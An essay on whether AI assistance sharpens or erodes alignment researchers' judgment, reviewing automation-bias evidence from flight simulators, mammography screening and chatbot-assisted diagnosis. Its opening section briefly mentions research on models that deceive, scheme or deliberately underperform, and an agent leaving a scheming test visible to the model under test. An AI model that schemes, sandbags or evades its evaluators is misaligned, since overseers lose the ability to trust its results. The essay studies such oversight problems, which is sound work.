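# Does AI assistance sharpen or erode the judgment of alignment researchers?

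## What it means for a researcher's judgment to improve or decline

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work now concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks as "agents" with little supervision. Alignment researchers look for situations in which a model deceives its users, cheats on a task or helps with something dangerous, and they test training methods that might prevent this. They often use language models in this work, sometimes including the model they are testing. That help could make researchers better or worse at noticing mistakes, and most of the careful measurements relevant to this question come from other professions.

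### The work and who does it

A typical project might start from a question like "does this model behave differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching?" The researcher designs a situation that would reveal the difference, writes code that runs the model through it a few hundred times, reads some of the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did), scores them, and decides what the scores mean. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call the end product an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The published verdict can be very short. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.1, it put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" rather than "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less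 certain.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual research, where almost the only way to check an argument is for people to think about it.

Alignment researchers now use language models in nearly every step of their work. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a guide by the alignment researchers John Hughes and Ethan Perez, calls coding assistants essential. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers to let AI write all of their code in a 30-hour project and to spend their time choosing experiments and forming hypotheses. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and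 20 of them went to manual review. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, also had Claude Opus 4.6 debug the software for the model's own evaluation.

Some experiments go further and hand whole projects to AI. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude proposed ideas, ran the experiments and analyzed the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had their agents write up each method as a short paper, because the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

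So far, people still make the broader judgments. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, humans set the research targets, judge how far a result applies beyond the experiment that produced it, and decide whether the evidence as a whole is enough. "Judgment" here means the ability to make these decisions, along with the more basic ability to notice that a number is wrong.

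### What counts as an error

An error here is any mistake by a person or a model that would change a conclusion if somebody noticed it. Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a script that scores 500 test runs for deception, and the script cannot read 100 of the runs because their output is garbled. A careful programmer would make the script stop or at least count the failures, but this script skips them and reports deception in 8 of the remaining 400 runs, or 2%. If 30 of the skipped runs also contained deception, the true rate is 38 in 500, nearly four times as high. The researcher may not notice the error, because the script doesn't crash and 2% is a believable result.

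In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the code that read participants' answers to one set of questions accepted only one format and silently dropped answers written any other way. It dropped 25.8% of the answers from people working alone but only 0.08% from one of the AI-assisted groups, whose answer form left less room for variation. This bug produced most of that group's apparent advantage on those questions. The researchers caught the bug and recovered the answers. They had used AI tools for coding but do not report whether a tool or a person wrote the faulty code.

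Other errors that models make seem less like those a colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see it.

A researcher can also err by rejecting a sound result. Judgment improves when someone catches more real errors without rejecting more good work. If a researcher gets better at one and worse at the other, we have to weigh the gain against the loss to tell whether their judgment has improved overall.

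### Automation bias, from the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without giving contrary evidence due weight. The idea comes from aviation psychology. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flight task. Each had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of them, a computer aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

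Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong prompt on six more. Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research, gives the averages:

- Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission.
- Students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, although the gauges contradicted them. Acting on a wrong suggestion from a machine is an error of commission.

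The aid still raised the total score, because it helped students on the 88 events where it worked properly. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid would therefore have looked like a success to anyone who recorded only the total.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Neither a reminder to verify nor extra training reduced errors of omission, and only the training affected errors of commission.

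Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all of the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had five other indicators of fire available, and they said afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Both errors apply fairly directly to research. A researcher who reads only the 20 transcripts that a model flagged out of 1,000 makes an error of omission by missing whatever is in the other 980. A researcher who copies a model's summary of an experiment into a paper, even though the data table beside the summary contradicts it, makes an error of commission.

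### Reliance, skill and teamwork

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The opposite failure is underreliance, which *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates with a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue for distinguishing reliance from trust, since trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do. Skitka's students, for example, had a low opinion of the aid but followed it at a high rate. It is also safer to read "overreliance" as a description of results than as a diagnosis of laziness. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer support in health care, warn that the word hides several causes and that more training will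 not fix all of them.

Deskilling happens when a person loses an ability because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. For example, a researcher who used to spot bad scoring code at a glance may no longer be able to after two years of not writing scoring code. A newcomer who never learned to write it hasn't been deskilled, but may never develop the ability to spot the bad code.

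Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some experiments compare the pair only with the unaided person, a weaker test that a pair can pass while doing worse than the AI alone.

### Three questions, three experiments

"Does AI help or harm judgment?" is really several questions, and no single comparison settles all of them.

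To measure how accurate people are while they have the AI, experimenters randomly assign them to work with or without it on cases where the right answer is known. The cases have to include enough AI mistakes for a meaningful count. A good system makes few, so experimenters often add some deliberately.

Finding out how AI use affects researchers' unaided accuracy requires testing them without the AI before they start using it and again after a long enough period of use. A laboratory study that lasts one afternoon cannot detect deskilling, however well designed it is. Ideally, a similar group works without the AI throughout, since skill can change for other reasons.

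To test whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two, an experimenter needs to score the person alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same cases.

For the accuracy questions, one total is not enough, as the flight simulator showed. It helps to split the cases by whether the AI got them right:

q0 = Pr(person right | AI wrong)

q1 = Pr(person right | AI right)

The vertical bar reads "given that". The correction rate, q0, is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person is right, and the agreement rate on correct answers, q1, is the share of the AI's right answers on which the person is also right. Both can be calculated even for someone who never saw the AI's answers, because the experimenter can compare the person's answers with the AI's afterwards. Shi and colleagues use these measures to study people who check AI answers. Other measures track changes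 of mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, tracks whether people keep a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. This isolates the effect of the advice more cleanly, but it only works if people commit to an answer before they see the advice.

If the AI is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the person's overall accuracy is

p × q0 + (1 − p) × q1

so when p is small, q1 dominates the total.

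### A worked example

In an invented case, an AI labels 1,000 transcripts as deceptive or not, and 100 of its labels are wrong. A reviewer working unaided on the same transcripts has q0 = 0.70 and q1 = 0.80. When the reviewer can see the AI's labels and reasons, q0 falls to 0.45 and q1 rises to 0.92. The last column shows a reviewer who always copies the AI.

| | Unaided | With AI help | Copies the AI |
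|---|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI is wrong (of 100) | 70 | 45 | 0 |
| Right where the AI is right (of 900) | 720 | 828 | 900 |
| Right in total (of 1,000) | 790 | 873 | 900 |
| AI errors missed | 30 | 55 | 100 |

With help, the reviewer is right on 83 more transcripts but, on the same day, also misses 25 more of the AI's errors.

The reviewer's total accuracy improved, but total accuracy is a poor measure of judgment, because the copyist scores even higher and catches none of the AI's errors. The loss also doesn't show up in total accuracy when the AI is reasonably good. With these values of q0 and q1, help would lower total accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 32% of cases.

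Whether the help is worthwhile depends largely on what the review is for. It adds 25 missed errors and removes 108 wrongly rejected labels, cutting those from 180 to 72. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the help does more good than harm. That reverses once a missed error is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected label (108/25). Missed errors are probably below that threshold when a reviewer is sorting transcripts for a first look, but quite possibly above it when the reviewer's labels decide whether a company releases a model.

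The pair also falls short of complementarity, with 873 right against 900 for the AI alone. Assistance also makes the reviewer less useful as a second opinion, which the table does not show. A perfect referee would pick the right label whenever either the reviewer or the AI had it. That referee would get 970 right with the unaided reviewer but only 945 with the assisted one, because the assisted reviewer's mistakes overlap more with the AI's.

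None of these figures measure deskilling. If q0 returns to 0.70 once the AI is removed, the reviewer had only been relying on it. If q0 is 0.60 instead, and the transcripts are no harder than before, the reviewer has lost some skill.

### Why start with medicine

To calculate q0, someone has to know which of the AI's answers are wrong, and in alignment research people often disagree about that. Medicine has the same problem, but less badly, because a tissue sample or a few years of follow-up can show whether a patient had cancer on the day a doctor read the scan.

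Medical studies also test experts, who matter most for alignment because they could have caught the AI's mistakes. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who may follow a machine because they know too little to question it. Doctors have years of training and a record of unaided performance for comparison. Medical researchers also often run randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so a difference between the groups is hard to attribute to keener or more skillful doctors choosing to use it.

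Reading medical scans is far from a perfect match for alignment research. A doctor reads thousands of scans, usually with a short list of possible answers, and the AI involved is often an image classifier that gives a score without an argument. An alignment researcher may face a given problem only once, while reading a fluent AI-written argument for the wrong conclusion.

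## Radiologists reading mammograms with wrong and with reliable AI advice

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Radiologists often rate mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, where categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on this scale. The screen showed a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system, though no such system existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

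| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column is q1 and the last is q0. The groups differ by less than 3 points on q1, but q0 more than doubles with experience. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would therefore see little difference between its newest and its best.

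Experience helped most clearly when the wrong suggestion was too high. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of how far such suggestions swayed them, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. But even the very experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms.

The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% doesn't measure the harm done by bad advice, because nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been hard anyway. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since a 1 in place of a 2 usually changes nothing for the patient. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that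 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms with advice from a real AI, but secretly shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned their first reading for the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Adding a heat map of the image regions behind the AI's rating cut both figures to about 17%.

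Pesapane has since written a column for radiology teachers, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026). He recommends forming your own reading before looking at the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection available. That may be good advice, but a difference of about two points is weak evidence for it. He also warns that heat maps can make a wrong assessment more convincing, although they helped in the Milan experiment.

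### Cancers that the machine did not mark

The wrong suggestions in these experiments encouraged errors of commission. The best early evidence on errors of omission comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), a predecessor of today's AI. CAD marked suspicious areas of a mammogram and left the interpretation to the radiologist. American clinics adopted it widely, but according to Pesapane's column, later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

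Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004, *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*) gave 20 British readers (radiologists and other trained staff) 60 cases with marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Thirty of the patients had cancer. The researchers had picked cases on which the software did badly. It marked the wrong place on 11 of the cancers and marked nothing on another 9. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without CAD.

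Readers with CAD correctly recalled the patient for more tests 21% of the time on the nine unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without it. Experienced colleagues who reviewed the films afterwards thought that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. With those six excluded, readers with CAD still did worse on the unmarked cancers, recalling 33% compared with 54% for readers without it.

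The readers with CAD had a sensible reason to be less wary of unmarked cases. The software was known to place about two marks per case, so a case with none stood out. In the sets of 60 cases that these readers had seen in an earlier trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers about the change. The absence of marks also helped them with healthy women. They correctly cleared 94% of the unmarked normal cases, compared with 88% for readers without CAD. Some didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

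The study did not randomly assign readers to use CAD, so the two groups may have differed. But the CAD group included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), which would, if anything, have favored that group.

The earlier trial had itself found no average effect from CAD when 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that a gain and a loss had canceled out. They scored each reader's skill without CAD as

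skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader recalls and specificity is the share of healthy women that the reader clears. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 points. For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%. The software had correctly marked only 4 of those 15.

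CAD may have led the best readers to miss cancers they would have caught without it. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, cites this result to argue that experts are no better than others at noticing such influence. But the result comes from six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the cutoff between skilled and less skilled readers after seeing where the effects were. They also selected those six by their scores without CAD, so some of the decline could be regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to how many cancers they found. When they looked separately at the cancers that CAD had failed to mark, they found no significant effect. I would treat the reanalysis as a reason to look for harm to experts, and Alberdi's experiment as the better evidence for errors of omission.

 

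*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a current commercial AI and compared the same readers with and without it, which Dratsch's experiment did not do. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

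The radiologists did better on the false alarms with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of these women compared with 21% when reading alone. This may be because the AI showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score can reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's marks scored 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall on their own, but only two did with the AI. The readers may also simply have recalled fewer women the second time, which would push both results in the observed directions. The study can't rule that out because everyone read without the AI first.

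The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. In a column, Pesapane attributes the drop in sensitivity to readers searching less, but a 6% change in gaze seems small when sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have seen the cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, as Alberdi and colleagues had suggested about CAD.

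Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. A specialist can check the spot a false alarm marks and dismiss it, but has to search the whole image to find something the AI missed. However, the evidence for this difference comes from separate small studies, none of which was designed to test it.

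### The Swedish screening trial

All these experiments showed people many more AI errors than they would meet in a clinic. The MASAI trial in Sweden measured AI in ordinary screening, without planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

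Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also offered marks on suspicious areas, but only after the radiologist had looked without them. The radiologists always made the final decision, but they were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

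Lång and colleagues designed this procedure to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. The scores were accurate enough to justify some deference. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, and one for about every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

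| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings needed (interim analysis) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 readings an hour, this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

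The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. According to Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the full trial, 1.4 more than the 5.0 found by standard reading. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of cancers in both groups, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening or never. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but it can expose a woman to needless treatment if it finds one that would never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this concern because the interim count of in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, was 60 with AI and 38 without.

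Other screening programmes have seen similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI, cancer detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

Radiologists in real screening can also rely too little on AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, an AI served as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. According to DOTmed, a medical trade outlet, the radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI's flags more often turned out to be cancer. This underreliance probably reduced the benefit of the AI.

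### How often the AI has to be wrong

Pesapane's column compares Taib's result with another study from the same month, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists. It argues that the person reading with the AI explains the difference. A simpler part of the explanation is that the AI was wrong on 28 of Taib's 60 cases. In the 2025 eye-tracking experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with a commercial AI than without it.

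Dratsch's figures for very experienced radiologists show how much the error rate matters. If a share p of the suggestions is wrong, their overall accuracy is

p × 45.5% + (1 − p) × 82.3%

The experiment did not measure how accurate the same radiologists would be with no suggestions, so suppose they would rate 75% of mammograms correctly.

| Wrong suggestions | Overall accuracy | Change from 75% | AI errors the radiologist also gets wrong, per 1,000 mammograms |
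|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.3% | −3.7 points | 164 |
| 20% | 74.9% | −0.1 points | 109 |
| 10% | 78.6% | +3.6 points | 55 |
| 2% | 81.6% | +6.6 points | 11 |

The radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion the same way in every row. The suggestions do more harm than good if more than about 20% of them are wrong (7.3/36.8), and help overall if fewer are. So the results of Dratsch's experiment and the Swedish trial can both be right. The same arithmetic applies to trials that plant errors in a chatbot's advice to doctors.

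The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that these radiologists would score 75% alone. If they would score only 70%, the break-even point rises to about 33%, and the suggestions would have helped them slightly even in Dratsch's experiment, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

The relevant figure for missed cancers is the proportion that the AI misses, which can be much larger than its error rate over all scans. The AI missed 35% of cancers in Taib's test set and two thirds in Alberdi's. In the interim analysis of the Swedish trial, only 6 of the 244 cancers found with AI support had scored 7 or below, too low for the software to offer marks. Some interval cancers presumably scored low as well. Based on the final sensitivity of 80.5%, the AI left 2% of all cancers unmarked if no interval cancers scored low, and 22% if all of them did.

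The table also assumes that people's behavior stays the same as errors become rarer, and it may not. Alberdi's readers judged an unmarked film by what unmarked films had meant before, and someone who has seen the AI be right 49 times out of 50 has even more reason to go along with it. Suppose that very experienced radiologists stopped catching the AI's errors once only 2% of its suggestions were wrong. Their accuracy would be 80.7%, still well above 75%, so the change would not show in the total, just as it did not in the flight simulator. Lång and colleagues warn that showing AI-supported screening to be safe could itself lead to over-reliance over time.

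### What the trial did not measure

The Swedish trial compared standard screening by two radiologists with AI-supported screening that usually used one, so it does not isolate how AI affects one person's judgment. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, which a test of complementarity would need. Sánchez notes that the trial's endpoints did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

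Its interim figures also cannot be used to calculate q0 for cancers that the AI scored low. The radiologists caught six of these, but the analysis came too early to count the ones they missed. The setting was favorable too, since all the reading took place at one site with one AI system, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging.

The trial did not test whether the radiologists' own skill changed. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people read with AI on some days and without it on others. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, the standard group's results would have been worse, and AI-supported screening would have looked better by comparison. There is no obvious sign that this happened. The researchers had planned for 5 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group,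 based on the programme's existing record, and the interim analysis found 5.1. But some radiologists could have got worse without a visible change in the detection rate for the whole service, and nobody tested the 16 radiologists individually without AI before and after the trial.

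## Doctors who consulted a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Unlike a screening AI, a chatbot gives reasons and replies to objections, and doctors can choose not to consult it. Alignment researchers use language models in much the same way, so trials of chatbots in diagnosis resemble their situation more closely than mammography does. Fluent, confident prose might also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

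### What a chatbot adds when nobody tampers with it

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which doctors could use GPT-4.

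GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, whose median score was 76% with it and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +8 points. But GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% when the researchers gave it the cases with a prompt they had refined in advance, so a doctor who copied those answers would have outscored most of the others.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted the model badly. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used a language model only once or never. Some doctors may also have read a right answer and rejected it, which would be underreliance. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

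Three other trials found larger gains. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gave 92 doctors cases about treatment and testing decisions. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using language models. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six cases from Goh's trial and instructed GPT-4 to compare its own reasoning with the doctor's.

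| Task and participants | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors (Goh, medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and testing, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 58 trained doctors in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Diagnosis, 70 doctors (Everett) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |

The AI alone scored highest in every row, so none of these trials showed complementarity. But its lead over the assisted doctors in the second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance.

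Some of the gain also depends on the scoring. In the trial on treatment and testing, graders gave credit for right answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones, which favors doctors who write more. Adjusting for the length of the answers reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. The share of answers that could have led to severe harm was about the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

### Three wrong answers out of six

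The models in those trials were usually right, so we can't learn much from the totals about how doctors respond to a wrong answer. In the summer of 2025, a group at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested this by planting errors in a chatbot's answers (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to judge six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, or ignore it and use conventional resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations as the model had written them, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

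The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), describes a scoring scheme that closely follows the one from Goh's trial. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
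| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted drop in correct leading diagnoses on the flawed cases was about 37 points. The doctors would then have gotten the leading diagnosis right on between 54% and 62% of the flawed cases, depending on whether we use the adjusted or raw difference.

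NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who didn't read the recommendations couldn't have been misled by them, so the drop among those who did was probably larger, perhaps around 50 points. This estimate is rough because some doctors may have consulted ChatGPT for only some cases, and those who noticed one error may have become warier of the sound advice too.

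The reasoning score may understate the damage. In Everett's trial, which used the same kind of scoring, the leading diagnosis earned at most two of the 19 points for each case. Goh's graders also gave full credit for sensible reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. A doctor can therefore adopt the chatbot's mistaken diagnosis, argue for it competently and still score well. A reviewer who grades a research report mainly on its methods and presentation could likewise rate it highly even if its conclusion is wrong.

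The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether half-corrupted advice is better than none. The 42.6% that unaided doctors scored in the other Pakistani trial may not be a fair baseline, because doctors with unaltered advice scored 71.4% in that trial and 84.9% in this one, so the cases or the grading may well have differed. The 20 hours of training may have helped doctors resist the chatbot's errors, though not completely, and the trial had no untrained group to test this.

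The study was also small, took place in one country and used invented cases. As in the mammogram experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than in normal use. The written format could bias the result in either direction. Doctors might take more care with a real patient. But a written case puts the contrary evidence on the page, whereas in a consultation a wrong suggestion could stop the doctor from asking the question that would expose the error.

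### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor and a chatbot may independently give the same wrong answer to a misleading case. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the rest, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

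When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of overreliance than the full 55.8%, because some doctors would have made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), because there were few doctors and few wrong suggestions to compare.

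The Lahore trial avoids this problem because both of its groups judged the same cases. Researchers who audit their own use of AI usually lack this comparison. If a researcher and a model both misread an experiment, the error might come from the model or from a confusing experiment, and only a colleague who works on it without the model can help tell which.

The assistant did help overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with its help and 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the unassisted doctors look anything up. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

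Specialists may benefit less from a chatbot's help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Most of the doctors who had benefited gained much less when the model's answers were biased.

### Citations and misplaced confidence

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared doctors' unaided answers with their answers when they had a model's help. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right, and doctors who had been right kept the right answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong.

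The doctors also rated whether each source that the model cited supported its answer. These ratings went with large differences in behavior:

| | No cited source rated as supporting | At least one rated as supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 34% | 77% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 8% | 65% |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

Doctors were more likely to follow both good and bad advice when they thought a source supported it, and the gap between how often they followed each was smaller. The citations seem to have made doctors trust the advice more in general, without much helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

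This pattern is a reason to doubt that references alone will protect readers from wrong answers, because a source can be real and support one sentence of an answer whose conclusion is wrong. It doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources generously.

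The format of a model's answer can also affect doctors' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on doctors reading radiology cases. Neither the model's standard output nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy compared with no AI.

### A warning light for doubtful answers

A system could flag suspect answers instead of asking doctors to check everything. The Lahore group designed a second trial around this idea, which Lahore University of Management Sciences registered as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the person free to choose. As in the first trial, doctors judge six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, this time version 5.1, and three of the recommendations contain planted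 errors. Both groups of doctors see the errors, but only one group gets the nudge.

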